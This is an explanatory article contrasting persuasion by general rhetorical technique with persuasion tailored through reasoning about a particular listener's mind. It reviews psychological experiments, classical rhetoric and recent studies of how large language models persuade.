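# Persuasion by Rhetorical Technique and Persuasion by Reasoning about the Listener, in People and in AI Systems

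## What are the two kinds of persuasion?

Persuasion is the use of communication to change what someone believes, values or chooses. A persuader, whether a person or an AI system, can use rhetorical techniques that tend to work on people in general, or can work out what a particular listener knows and cares about and choose words to suit. Psychologists have studied persuasion since the early twentieth century. Researchers have run similar experiments on large language models (the systems that write the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT) since these came into wide use.

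Someone who wants a friend to adopt a vegan diet might give a stock speech about the suffering on factory farms, the emissions from cattle and the athletes who eat only plants. The persuader would give the same speech to anyone. Or the persuader might first ask whether the friend cares about animals, whether she worries about the climate and how much time she spends cooking. If she cares little about animals but worries about the climate and cooks for an hour every evening, the persuader could leave out the farms, compare the emissions of beef and lentils, and offer recipes that a keen cook would enjoy. The example comes from *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), which notes that a persuader could either ask about such values or infer them.

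The stock speech is persuasion by technique because its content would be the same whatever the listener knew or valued. The conversation that starts with questions is persuasion by reasoning about the listener because the persuader infers what this listener knows and values, and chooses the content accordingly. It would still be this second kind if the inference were wrong, for example if the persuader misjudged the friend and lectured her about animals.

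A rhetorical technique is a device that tends to work on people in general, such as an appeal to emotion or authority, a hint that an offer is about to run out, or a mass of ready-made arguments. Another is framing, which presents the same facts in different words or with a different emphasis, as when a surgeon says that nine in ten patients survive an operation rather than that one in ten dies. Either kind of persuasion can use any such device. A surgeon who gives every patient the survival figure is using a technique, but one who chooses it because this patient has just admitted that he is terrified of dying on the table is reasoning about the listener.

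Researchers disagree about whether persuasion requires an intention. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) count as persuasion any change in attitudes that results from exposure to a communication, where an attitude is a general evaluation of a person, object or issue. *Social representations and interface layout*, a paper on technology that encourages organ donation, cites a definition by Miller under which a message is persuasive if someone intends it to shape, reinforce or change another's responses. The first definition is easier to apply to machines, because an experimenter can measure a change in the listener without deciding whether a language model intends anything.

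### Theory of mind

Reasoning about a listener takes what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to understand behaviour in terms of beliefs, desires and other mental states. The classic test is the false-belief task, which Wimmer and Perner devised for young children in 1983. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) staged it with two dolls, Sally and Anne, in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. The child passes by pointing to the basket rather than the box, which shows that the child has kept Sally's belief apart from the facts.

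The experimenter asked two control questions, where the marble really was and where it had been in the beginning, to check that the children had followed the story. In a second round the marble ended up in the experimenter's pocket, which guarded against children who merely favoured one spot. Of the 27 typically developing preschoolers, 23 passed both rounds, as did 12 of the 14 children with Down's syndrome. The study was about autistic children's understanding of other minds, and 16 of the 20 autistic children failed both rounds. Wellman, Cross and Watson pooled results from 77 reports of such tasks and found that age matters a good deal, with children answering correctly half the time at 44 months and doing better than chance from about their fourth birthday.

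Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* that a child can pass the task without attributing any belief to Sally, by using the rule "people look for things where they last saw them". The task also only requires the child to predict what Sally will do, whereas a persuader has to change what she thinks.

That takes a different sort of knowledge, as *Planning with Theory of Mind* (Ho, Saxe and Cushman, 2022) shows with an example. Harold wants to eat at a Lebanese food truck. He saw it in the north lot this morning, but it has since moved to the south lot, and his friend Grace wants him to find it. Suppose Harold uses the building's south door only when the truck is in the south lot. Anyone who had noticed this habit could use his choice of door to predict where he was heading. But urging him to leave through the south door would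 not help, because he would still believe the truck was in the north lot and would walk there. If Grace tells him to look out of the south window, he sees the truck, and his belief changes.

Someone who knows only that the south door goes with the south lot has an associative model of Harold, a record of which cues go with which behaviour. Grace has a causal model, which represents the beliefs and desires that produce his behaviour, so she can pick out the belief that needs changing. Moore and colleagues, building on this work, call her ability planning theory of mind. It means using a causal understanding of someone's mental states to plan what to say or do to change them. In the vegan conversation, this includes both deciding to ask about cooking and choosing what to say after the answer. Asking is a form of elicitation, getting the listener to reveal what she knows or values. Giving her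 the emissions figure is disclosure, telling her a fact she may not have.

### The persuader's thinking and the listener's

In the 2026 paper, Moore and colleagues write of "rhetorical means that bypass mental state modeling", meaning that the persuader skips finding out what the listener thinks. People who write about manipulation often use "bypass" to describe influence that gets round the listener's own reasoning. Whether or not a persuader finds out what the listener thinks, the persuasion can either engage the listener's reasoning or get round it.

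| | The listener reasons about the message | The listener responds to a cue or a feeling |
|---|---|---|
| **The persuader works out what this listener thinks** | A tailored reason: "You said the climate worries you most. Here is what your weekly beef adds to your emissions." | A tailored appeal to a known fear: the persuader knows that the listener's father died of a heart attack, and dwells on the hospital ward. |
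| **The persuader does not** | An untailored argument full of facts: a speech with thirty statistics on farming, the same for every audience. | An untailored scarcity cue: "Only three places left on our vegan month!" |

Every example in the bottom row is persuasion by technique, including the fact-filled speech, which may be honest and well argued. The top row, persuasion by reasoning about the listener, includes using a grieving son's fear to persuade him. So knowing which kind of persuasion someone used is not enough to tell whether it was manipulative.

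The columns correspond to the best-known psychological theory of persuasion, Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model. Elaboration is how carefully a person thinks about the information that bears on an issue. It ranges from no thought at all to scrutiny of every argument, depending on the person's motivation (such as whether the issue affects them) and ability (such as whether they know enough and are free from distraction). In Petty and Cacioppo's example, the Secretary of the Treasury proposes a tax reform. One citizen goes to the library, consults tax attorneys and reworks his own taxes under the new system. Another backs the plan because the Secretary seems credible. The first has taken the central route, on which attitudes change through weighing the merits, and the second has taken the peripheral route, on which they change in response to a simple cue such as an expert or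 attractive source. According to the theory, attitudes that change by the central route last longer, predict behaviour better and are more resistant to later counter-argument.

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested the two routes on 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri. Each student heard a recorded case for making seniors pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. Half were told the change might come the following year, when it would affect them, and half that it would come in ten years. Some heard eight strong arguments, with statistics and data, and others heard eight weak ones, such as the story of a friend who took such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job. Some were told the report came from a class at a local high school, and others that it came from a national commission under a Princeton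 professor. When the exam was ten years off, the source significantly affected how much students agreed. When it was a year off, the source had no significant effect and the quality of the arguments mattered more. The evidence that the source's effect changed was fairly thin (p < .05, against p < .02 for the arguments), but Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, found the same pattern with magazine advertisements that featured either sports celebrities or average citizens.

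The exam study also shows that the two questions in the table are separate. The people who made the tapes knew nothing about individual students, so all of the persuasion was by technique. Students still moved between the columns when the experimenters changed a date. The elaboration likelihood model describes how the listener processes a message, not how the persuader arrived at it, as Moore and colleagues also stress. They expect tailored arguments to do better with listeners who think hard, which is plausible, but they offer this as a hypothesis for future work.

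The number of arguments can also act as a cue. An earlier experiment by Chaiken had compared messages with two arguments and messages with six. Petty and colleagues objected that a listener could notice which message had more arguments without thinking about any of them, so they kept the number at eight and varied only the quality. A speech with thirty statistics may therefore persuade some listeners by its reasoning and others just because it contains so many statistics.

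### Measuring persuasion

According to Moore and colleagues, most studies of persuasion by language models ask people for their views before and after a conversation. The change alone is a poor measure of persuasion, because people's views also shift when they think about an issue again or answer the same question twice. Experimenters therefore add a control group that is not exposed to the persuasion, ideally assigning people to the groups at random.

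Suppose both groups start with an average agreement of 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. After the conversation, the persuaded group averages 52, while the control group, which chatted about something else, averages 43. The effect is the difference between 52 and 43, or nine percentage points. The same result expressed as a proportion of 43 is a rise of 21 percent, which sounds much more impressive. Some studies instead report the share of people who agree, also in percentage points. If everyone moves up nine points, the average rises by nine, but the share who agree may hardly change if few people started just below the dividing line.

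In the exam study, students rated their agreement from 1 to 11 and judged the exams on four other scales, such as good to bad. The researchers converted the answers into standard scores, which give each answer's distance from the average in standard deviations, a measure of typical spread. Agreement averaged 0.21 when the source was expert and −0.21 when it was the high-school class, a gap of 0.42. If answers on a 0–100 scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, that gap would be about ten points. Students gave no ratings beforehand, so for a baseline the researchers surveyed 18 others who had heard no tape, hiding the exam question among other campus issues so that nobody would dwell on it. They ran this survey about two years after the main experiment, which is a weakness, although the answers did not differ significantly from those in a pilot study done around the time of the experiment.

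When the listener has to pick one of several options, experimenters can count how often the listener picks the one the persuader wants and compare that with how often it would happen if the persuader revealed facts at random.

### Telling the two kinds apart

The size of a persuasive effect does not show how the persuader achieved it. Moore and colleagues observed in 2025 that a language model in an open conversation may have adjusted its words to the listener, or may simply have learned persuasive arguments and rhetorical techniques from its training data. Reading the transcript is not enough to tell which method was used, because a persuader who has thought hard about a listener may conclude that a stock speech is right for her and deliver it word for word.

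The test is whether the message changes when what the listener knows or values changes and everything else stays the same. In another of Ho and colleagues' stories, Grace wants Harold to find the food truck without revealing its location to their officemate Luke. She falsely announces that there are free T-shirts in the south lot. Both men believe her, but only Harold wants a T-shirt, so only he goes. If Harold didn't want one, or if Luke wanted one too, her plan would fail and she would need a different message. The vegan stock speech would stay the same whatever the listener knew or valued.

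The test requires a change that the persuader could discover, either because the experimenter reveals it or because the listener will answer a question about it. If the message then stays the same, the persuader may not have found out what the listener thought, or may have found out and not used it. The MindGames experiments, which Moore and colleagues built around a persuasion game, separate these failures by showing some persuaders the listener's knowledge and values and hiding them from others. A language model may also word its answer differently each time it runs, so a single altered sentence proves little. Researchers have to compare many conversations and check which facts and appeals the persuader chose.

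A persuader can change the message to suit the listener without using a causal model of the listener's mind. An experienced salesman may have one patter for young parents and another for pensioners, and repeat each because it has sold cars before. Ho and colleagues call this habit, which means choosing whatever has tended to work without representing the listener's mind. They think habit guides much of what people do to influence one another, and that it works well as long as the situation resembles earlier ones. The stricter form of the test therefore uses a listener whose combination of knowledge and values is new to the persuader, such as a pensioner who wants a car for racing. The salesman has no practised patter for this customer, so he has to work out what the customer believes about the car and wants from it.

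## Does rhetoric do without knowledge of the listener?

Plato would have called the salesman's patter a knack. In the *Gorgias* (translated by W. R. M. Lamb in *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1925), Socrates refuses to count rhetoric as an art and compares it to cookery. A doctor has studied the patient's body and can explain why a treatment works, whereas a cook relies on routine, "merely preserving a memory of what is wont to result". Socrates' complaint is partly moral, since orators and cooks both aim at pleasure rather than at what is good for people. He also objects that orators lack knowledge. Plato's orator has an associative model of his audience, in that he knows which phrases go with applause but not why.

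Socrates accepts that a knack can work. He thinks that if a cook and a doctor had to convince a jury of children that they understood food, the doctor would starve. He also gets his opponent Callicles to agree that a performer can gratify a whole crowd at once, as flute-players do. Such a performer doesn't need to know anything about the individuals in the crowd.

In the *Phaedrus* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1914), Plato describes what rhetoric would need to become an art. A speaker must analyse the soul as a doctor analyses the body, and cannot rely on practice and routine. He has to find out whether all souls are alike or come in several kinds, and what affects each kind. He must also classify speeches, match them to the kinds of soul, and explain why a speech persuades one soul but not another. When he meets an actual man, he must recognise which kind of soul the man has, and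 know when to speak and when to keep silent.

After Phaedrus remarks that this sounds like a great task, Socrates considers a shortcut that some teachers of rhetoric offered. They said that nobody in the courts cares about the truth, so a speaker need only tell the jury what sounds likely, even if something else happened. *Eros in Plato's Phaedrus* (2010) argues that Plato rejects the sophists' rhetoric because it fails to persuade, although he also thinks it gets in the way of philosophy. Plato gives no evidence that this rhetoric fails to persuade, and the claim fits badly with the example of the starving doctor.

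In *Rhetoric*, Aristotle notes that some people speak well through practice and others without preparation, and asks why both succeed. He defines rhetoric as the ability to see the available means of persuasion in any given case. The speaker himself supplies three of them: the character he shows in the speech, the emotion he stirs in the audience, and the argument.

All of these techniques depend on knowing something about people. According to Aristotle, a speaker who wants to make someone angry has to know three things: what state of mind angry people are in, whom they get angry with, and on what grounds. He thought anger comes from an undeserved slight, so a sick man resents people who disregard his illness and a poor man resents people who disregard his poverty. Argument also requires knowledge of the listeners. Its main form in rhetoric is the enthymeme, a short argument that leaves out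 whatever the audience can fill in, so a speaker who misjudges the audience will leave out the wrong thing. To show that Dorieus won a crown, a speaker need only say that he won at the Olympic games, because everybody knows the prize is a crown.

Aristotle says that rhetoric studies what persuades types of people, not particular individuals. He compares it to medicine, which studies what will cure a class of patients rather than what will cure Socrates or Callias, because individuals vary without limit and can't be known systematically. Book II describes the types. Young men care more for honour than for money because they have never had to do without money, and they trust people because few have cheated them. Old men have gone without money and been cheated, so they are suspicious and add "perhaps" to everything. The rich man is "a prosperous fool". These are shrewd generalisations from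 observing the men around him. He did not count how many young men preferred honour, and his advice would fail with a young man who cared more for money.

Aristotle's *Rhetoric* says that people love to hear a general statement of what they already believe about their own case. A man with bad neighbours, for example, will agree that nothing is more annoying than neighbours. The speaker therefore has to guess which subjects his hearers hold views on, and what those views are. He could instead ask them, as Socrates does in Plato's *Gorgias*. Socrates insists on short questions and answers, but later gives a long speech because, he explains, Polus had not understood his short answers.

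### From people in general to one person

So rhetoric does rely on knowledge of the listener. A technique contains a good deal of it, which someone else gathered earlier from other people. For example, someone first noticed that shoppers hurry when stock runs low, and a persuader who writes "only three places left" uses that discovery without having to repeat it. The technique doesn't include any inference about the particular listener being addressed.

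Knowledge of listeners can be broad or narrow. Suppose a fundraiser wants money for a town's lifeboat.

| What she relies on | What she does | What would make her do something else |
|---|---|---|
| People in general pity suffering that they can picture. | She describes one sailor's drowning. | Nothing about the listener |
| Young men, as Aristotle thought, want honour. | She offers a young man his name on the boat. | The listener's age |
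| This man has told her that he gives only to charities that publish their accounts. | She shows him the accounts. | A different answer from him |

The middle row is the hard one to classify. A fundraiser who sees a young man and concludes that he wants honour has made an inference about him, though a weak one based only on his age. If he cares only about money, she will still offer to put his name on the boat, because she gives all young men the same speech.

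A speaker can know how a particular listener will react without knowing the cause. A barman may have noticed that one of his regulars always orders another drink when somebody mentions the regular's boat, but he knows only the association and may have no idea why it works. Aristotle's account of anger applies to everyone, yet it gives a cause, so a speaker could use it to devise a provocation that nobody had tried before.

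### Associative and causal models

Ho and colleagues distinguish associative models, which they call predictive models, from causal models by what a person can predict with them. She can use either to predict what will follow something she observes, but only a causal model lets her predict the effects of changing something. For example, she may be able to predict the newspaper's arrival from an alarm clock that rings at six, but setting the alarm for five will not bring the paper any earlier.

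Statisticians write the first quantity as P(Y | X), the probability of Y given that X has occurred, and the second as P(Y | do(X)), the probability of Y if someone brings X about. In the food-truck story, the probability that Harold goes to the south lot, given that he uses the south door, is close to 1. If Grace merely talks him into using that door, that probability is close to 0.

A persuader can do well with associations and habits until something new happens. Grace may know from experience how Harold reacts when he reaches the north lot and finds no truck, but she can't learn from that experience how he would react to finding a gorilla there.

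To work that out, she needs something like a theory. Moore and colleagues connect causal theory of mind with the "theory-theory" of the psychologists Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman. On this account, people explain one another's behaviour by unseen beliefs and desires, much as physicists explain motion by forces, and children revise their theory of mind when evidence goes against it.

According to Ho and colleagues, such a theory helps with planning because it is abstract and has separate parts. "Harold wants Lebanese food" leaves out how much he wants it and why, so any way of removing the desire will work, whether Grace fills him up with pizza or tells him that the food is poisoned. Because the parts are separate, she can also change what he believes without changing what he wants. Planning this way takes effort because she has so many options. She could email him, show him a photograph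 of the truck or send his grandmother to the south lot. If she must also keep the news from a colleague, she has to go through the options again and discard any that would reveal it.

A causal model does not have to treat the listener as rational. In the studies reported in *Plans, habits, and theory of mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) found that people take account of what makes others act from habit rather than from a plan. A persuader who realises that a friend buys beef every Thursday out of habit might suggest a different shop instead of arguing.

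People may also have a way of tracking beliefs that takes less effort. In *Do humans have two systems to track beliefs and belief-like states?*, Apperly and Butterfill propose that a fast but inflexible system appears in infancy and lasts into adulthood, and that a slower, more flexible one develops later and draws on language and memory. The proposal is meant to explain why children fail the standard false-belief task until they are about four but seem to follow false beliefs much earlier. In one experiment, 15-month-olds watched an actor see a slice of watermelon go into a green box. The slice then moved to a yellow box while she could not see it. The infants looked longer when she reached into the yellow box than the green one, as if they had expected her to be wrong.

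Apperly and Butterfill base the idea on research into numbers. Infants of 14 months who have seen two or three objects go into a box tend to search it once for each object, but after seeing four they tend to search only once. Apperly and Butterfill call this a signature limit, a seemingly arbitrary point of failure that shows which system is at work. They suggest that the fast system for beliefs may cope with where someone thinks a ball is, but not with the belief that there is no red ball in the cupboard, and that it may also miss how beliefs combine with desires. These were conjectures at the time. Low, Apperly and colleagues argue in *Cognitive Architecture of Belief Reasoning in Children and Adults* that such limits explain why both children and adults do better on some tasks than on others.

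The fast system differs from an associative model because it tracks something like a belief, but it would still be a poor tool for persuasion. A persuader with only this system could predict where a listener would look, but would struggle to plan what to tell him, because the message has to state a claim and connect it with something he wants.

### A difference of degree or of kind?

There is a good case that reasoning about the listener is just technique with finer categories. A speaker who starts with one generalization about everybody can divide people by age, then by age and wealth, then by what they say they care about. If he goes on long enough, each group will contain one person, and he will still be doing the same thing he did at the start. Planning can also turn into habit. Ho and colleagues point out that if Grace had to direct Harold to the truck every day, she would stop working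 out how to do it. They add that expertise consists largely of such habits, finely tuned to the situation. Even asking questions can be routine. A salesman may open with "Do you have children?" because his sales go better when he does.

The best argument for a difference in kind concerns what to ask and what to leave unsaid. Suppose a daughter wants her widowed father to move into a flat near her. She knows that the neighbours eat together on Fridays, and that the flat has its own entrance, so he can come and go unseen. If he is afraid of loneliness, the dinners will attract him and the entrance will put him off. If he is afraid of interference, the reverse is true. She thinks the two fears equally likely. Suppose also that the right fact on its own persuades him 60 percent of the time, and that the wrong fact, or both together, never does. If she picks one fact at random, she succeeds 30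 percent of the time. If she asks him first which he fears and he answers honestly, she succeeds 60 percent of the time.

To see that the question is worth asking, she has to imagine each answer he might give, what she would say next and how he would take it. An associative model does not let her do this in a situation she has never met. She could learn by trial and error to ask first and then keep quiet about the dinners or the entrance, but she would need to practise on many fathers, and she has only one.

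Her advantage disappears if neither fact can do any harm. If the wrong fact simply had no effect on him, she could mention both and reach the same 60 percent without learning anything about him. A causal model is therefore useful mainly where saying too much can backfire, or where the persuader has little time to speak. Knowledge of listeners does shade gradually from people in general to one person, as the argument from finer categories holds, but that argument does not explain how anyone could work out the effect of a message they had never tried or seen tried.

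An experiment could test whether a persuader can do that. Each listener would hold one of three beliefs and one of three desires, and each of the nine combinations would call for a different message. The persuader would practise on six combinations that together include every belief and every desire, then try the other three. A persuader who has only learned what works on whom should do worse with the new listeners, and worst with those least like the old ones, whereas one who represents beliefs and desires separately should do about as well as before. The second persuader should also ask about whatever is still unknown, and stop once no answer would change the message.

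Failure would be harder to interpret than success. Moore and colleagues found that OpenAI's model o3 could persuade a rational bot when shown what the bot knew and valued, but not when o3 had to find this out itself. They warn that this pattern does not identify the cause. The model may lack a causal understanding of minds, or it may be bad at planning several steps ahead or at keeping track of what it has learned. Success would also be ambiguous if the "new" combinations were not new to the persuader. An experimenter can be fairly confident that an invented situation is unfamiliar to a human, but this is much harder with a language model because it is trained on so much text.

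## How well do rhetorical techniques work on people about whom nothing is known?

Experimenters who study rhetorical technique usually give two versions of a message to two random groups of strangers, and they need no information about any individual.

### Framing

The best-known experiment of this sort is the Asian disease problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. Participants imagined that a disease would probably kill 600 Americans and chose between two programmes to fight it. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.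 Both programmes save 200 people on average. Gaines (2025) recounts in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* that about 70 percent of people chose the certain option when they read about lives saved, but only about 20 percent did when they read about deaths. So a persuader who favours the certain programme should describe it in terms of lives saved, even when they know nothing about the listener.

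Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, retested the framing effect and 12 other findings with 6,344 people in 36 samples. The framing effect held up, at about 53 to 67 percent of its original size, and so did two other effects of wording. In the first, from 1941, 62 percent of Americans said no when a pollster asked whether the country should allow speeches against democracy, but only 46 percent said yes when asked whether it should forbid them. In the second, people agreed more with a quotation when the experimenters credited it to someone they liked (George Washington, in the new version) than to someone they disliked (Osama bin Laden).

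David Mandel has argued that the disease result arises because readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. Joe and Leif (2013) tested this in *Exactly*, a post on the blog Data Colada, and found that the effect persisted with more precise wording. In autumn 2020, Gaines asked 1,000 Americans about relaxing pandemic restrictions. Responses to the two frames differed by only about five percentage points, which could easily be chance. He had accidentally made it easier to see that the options were equivalent by writing that one would save "200 of those 600 people". He compares his result with those of 11 other replications from that year. Most found effects at least as large as Klein and colleagues did, though none matched the original.

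Health campaigns that use framing recommend one action, such as vaccination, and describe either the benefits of taking it or the harm from not taking it. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) analysed 165 comparisons of gain and loss frames, with 50,780 participants. They found an average advantage for gains of r = 0.016, where r is the correlation between which version people received and how far they came to agree. That is less than one point on a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25. Reviews found no clear difference between the frames for exercise (*The effects of gain-loss framed message on physical activity attitudes*) or HPV vaccination (*Effects of Message Framing on Human Papillomavirus Vaccination*). In *The Association between Message Framing and Intention to Vaccinate*, an experiment on hepatitis A, people who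 read any of four framed messages were no keener to get the vaccine than people who read no message.

*The Psychological Science Accelerator's COVID-19 rapid-response dataset* reports an experiment during the pandemic in which nearly 16,000 people in 84 countries received advice on preventing infection. The gain version stressed that following the advice could protect them and others, and the loss version stressed that ignoring it could endanger them and others. People given the loss version scored 0.03 points higher on a seven-point scale of intention to follow the advice, which was not a statistically significant difference. Intentions averaged 6.47, leaving little room for an increase, but the wording also made no significant difference to views on pandemic policy. The loss version did make people more anxious, with an average of 2.58 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.30 for the gain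 version.

### Getting people to say yes

Compliance techniques are ways of getting someone to agree to a request. In the foot-in-the-door technique, the persuader makes a small request and, once the person agrees, makes a larger one. JoVE, which publishes educational science videos, gives the example of a salesperson who sells a customer a discounted phone and then suggests the most expensive data plan. People like to be consistent, so agreeing once makes them more likely to agree again.

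The door-in-the-face technique starts with a request so large that almost anyone would refuse it, then makes a smaller one. In 1975 Robert Cialdini and colleagues had assistants ask 72 students at Arizona State University to take some young delinquents to the zoo for two hours. The assistants first asked some of the students to volunteer at a juvenile detention centre for two days a week over two years. After refusing, these students agreed to the zoo trip much more often than students who had heard only the smaller request. Cialdini attributed this to reciprocity, because the person asking seems to have made a concession and the listener feels obliged to make one in return. Oliver Genschow and colleagues made the same requests of 410 people at the University of Cologne 45 years later and got almost the same pattern, as Genschow describes in SPSP's *Do social psychology findings persist over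 time*.

Although the second request depends on how the listener answers the first, this isn't reasoning about the listener. The assistants had prepared both requests before they met anyone, and they chose the first because they could count on almost everybody to refuse it.

Feeley and colleagues reviewed the experiments on door-in-the-face and found that it gets people to agree to a request but is far less successful at getting them to hand over money, according to Medical Xpress' *Famous door in the face persuasion strategy results* (2012). The technique would therefore look more effective to a fundraiser who counted pledges instead of donations.

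A simpler technique is to make a request and add that the listener is free to refuse. O'Keefe and Hoeken's data include 42 studies of it, with 22,233 participants and an average effect of r = 0.175. If half of all listeners agree overall, an effect of this size means that about 59 percent agree when the words are added and 41 percent when they are not. Few of the techniques they examined have a larger average effect.

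### Thirty choices, 1,149 studies

O'Keefe and Hoeken examined 30 rhetorical choices, including framing and reminding people that they can refuse. For each choice, they recalculated the results of a meta-analysis, which pools many earlier studies, using the same method each time. The meta-analyses covered 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants in total. The median of the 30 average effects was r = 0.10. Even this may be too high, because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published.

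These figures compare one message with another. If a funny advertisement and a serious one each persuade a third of viewers, the effect of humour is zero, although both advertisements work. The review therefore shows that the choice between two forms of a message usually matters little, but it cannot show that persuasion is weak.

| Choice | Studies | Average r | Where the next study's effect should fall (95%) |
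|---|---|---|---|
| Describing gains rather than losses | 165 | 0.02 | −0.15 to 0.18 |
| Telling a story | 34 | 0.07 | −0.11 to 0.24 |
| Making a threat stronger | 48 | 0.10 | −0.40 to 0.55 |
| Improving an offer before the customer answers ("that's not all") | 18 | 0.16 | −0.20 to 0.48 |
| Saying that the listener is free to refuse | 42 | 0.18 | −0.01 to 0.35 |
| Saying that even a tiny contribution helps | 34 | 0.22 | −0.01 to 0.43 |
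| Giving more evidence | 31 | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.40 |
| Confusing the listener briefly before giving a reason to agree ("disrupt-then-reframe") | 14 | 0.29 | 0.23 to 0.35 |

The last column gives prediction intervals. The more familiar confidence interval shows where the average effect probably lies. A prediction interval shows where the effect would probably fall if someone ran another similar study, which is what a persuader about to send a message needs to know. It is roughly

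M ± 2√(SE² + τ²)

where M is the average effect, SE is the uncertainty about that average, and τ (tau) is how much the true effect varies from one study to the next.

Suppose a hospice is deciding whether its appeal should tell one patient's story or describe its work in general terms. On a 0–100 scale of willingness to give, with a standard deviation of 25, the 34 studies of stories imply an average advantage of about 3.4 points. The confidence interval runs from about 1 to 5 points, so the average advantage is real. Working back from the published intervals gives a standard error (SE) of about 1 point and a standard deviation of true effects (τ) of about 4, so the prediction interval is 3.4 ± 2√(1 + 16), or roughly −5 to 12. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about one story in five will do worse than the general description. The hospice should still choose the story, but it can't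 be confident that this particular story will help. More studies of the same kind would hardly change that, because they would reduce SE but not τ. With a hundred times as many, the prediction interval would still run from about −5 to 11.

Of the 30 prediction intervals, 28 include both positive and negative values. O'Keefe and Hoeken then checked whether the effects became larger or steadier under particular conditions, such as with a female audience or a printed message, and found that they did not. The median effect was 0.07 with one condition specified and 0.06 with two, and almost all the intervals still included zero. This is some evidence against the idea that persuaders can keep improving by sorting people into finer categories. But only half of the 30 choices had enough studies for the check, and it used categories that a reviewer could easily find in a published report, which are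 much less specific than one person's moral values. Some researchers suspect that whether a gain or loss frame works better depends on how risky the listener thinks the recommended behaviour is. The evidence is mixed, and a persuader who wanted to use this would have to find out what the listener thinks.

Stronger threats persuade slightly better on average, but the interval for fear is one of the widest of all, so the next threat could easily backfire. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* argues that frightening health messages rarely change behaviour as intended. O'Keefe and Hoeken's average doesn't support a claim that strong, though their figures mix behaviour with attitudes and intentions. Their data also suggest that it is more useful to stress that the recommended action works, or that the listener is able to take it, than to stress the danger. Each had an effect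 of r = 0.20, about twice that of a stronger threat.

### The same rhetoric on twelve issues

Studies of persuasion typically use a single message to represent a whole category of messages. O'Keefe and Hoeken compare this to studying the difference between men and women by measuring one man and one woman. Blumenau and Lauderdale (2021), in *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, used 336 messages. They covered 12 issues in British politics, such as a sugar tax and a third runway at Heathrow, and 14 rhetorical elements, including metaphor, appeals to expertise, moral appeals and attacks on opponents' motives. For every combination, they wrote one argument in favour and one against, adapting speeches from Parliament where they could. In June 2019, they showed 3,317 people a pair of arguments on each of four issues and asked which argument in each pair was more persuasive.

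The researchers estimated each argument's strength from its wins and losses, much as chess players are rated, so beating a strong argument counted for more than beating a weak one. They then split that strength into the popularity of the argument's side of the issue, the average for its rhetorical element, and whatever was left over.

Appeals to authority were probably the most persuasive on average, though the researchers put the probability of that at only 53 percent. Metaphors and attacks on motives were clearly the least persuasive. The averages were fairly close together, and persuasiveness varied far more among arguments of the same type. Some appeals to authority were among the weakest arguments in the experiment. Comparisons with other countries were among the strongest arguments for nationalising the railways and among the weakest for closing large shops on Boxing Day.

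Appealing to an authority also seems to work better when the authority is someone other than the speaker. Northwestern University's *Who is persuasive?* (2025) studied ordinary people trying to change one another's political opinions, and found that persuaders were least successful when they stressed their own political knowledge.

People may call an argument persuasive without changing their minds, so Blumenau and Lauderdale ran a second experiment eight months later with 6,600 new respondents. Some read the strongest arguments for a policy alongside the weakest against it, and others read the weakest for it alongside the strongest against. Everyone then said whether they supported the policy. Support for the sugar tax was 19 percentage points higher in the first group, and five other issues showed gaps of more than ten points. The experiment had no group that read no arguments, so the 19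 points are the difference between two lopsided debates, and a campaign would gain less than that by making good arguments instead of saying nothing.

### Scale and skill

Small average effects can still matter a great deal when a message reaches many people, as O'Keefe and Hoeken accept. If a campaign reaches a million people and wins the votes of one in a hundred, it gains 10,000 votes, enough to decide a close election.

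But a large audience doesn't make the effect of a single message more predictable. If the hospice sends its one story to a million households, there is still about a one-in-five chance that the plain description would have done better. To come close to the average advantage of 3.4 points, it would have to use many different stories. A message sent to everybody also reaches people who dislike it. Pinar Yildirim and Camilo García-Jimeno found that campaign speeches that excite loyal supporters can put off undecided voters when the media cover the speeches widely (Knowledge at Wharton, *Why firing up the base can backfire in political campaigns*).

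Another reply is that experiments understate what a skilled speaker can do. Most use short written texts, and Blumenau and Lauderdale concede that a metaphor may work better aloud and that they may be bad at attacking people's motives. In writing, though, politicians' arguments taken from Parliament did no better than those the two academics wrote themselves. Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023), in *Is it the Message or the Messenger?*, played people speeches on immigration by Barack Obama and Donald Trump, and compared them with recordings of an actor reading the same words. In some circumstances the presidents changed beliefs more than the words alone could explain. The speaker therefore matters, but a famous president's advantage may owe more to his listeners' loyalties than to his skill.

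A skilled speaker may also be better at choosing which technique to use. But if he chooses by working out what his listener thinks, his success isn't evidence that technique alone persuades people.

### Listeners who recognise the technique

In 1994 the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the persuasion knowledge model, which describes how people respond once they realise someone is trying to persuade them. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) defines persuasion knowledge as consumers' familiarity with common marketing tactics and their assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve with those tactics.

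The first time a shopper reads a scarcity notice such as "only three places left", she may take it as information and hurry. After the notice has stayed up for a month, she recognises it as a sales tactic. She may then ignore it, look for the catch or go elsewhere. Whether the technique works now depends on what she knows, and a persuader who knows nothing about her can't tell whether she has recognised it.

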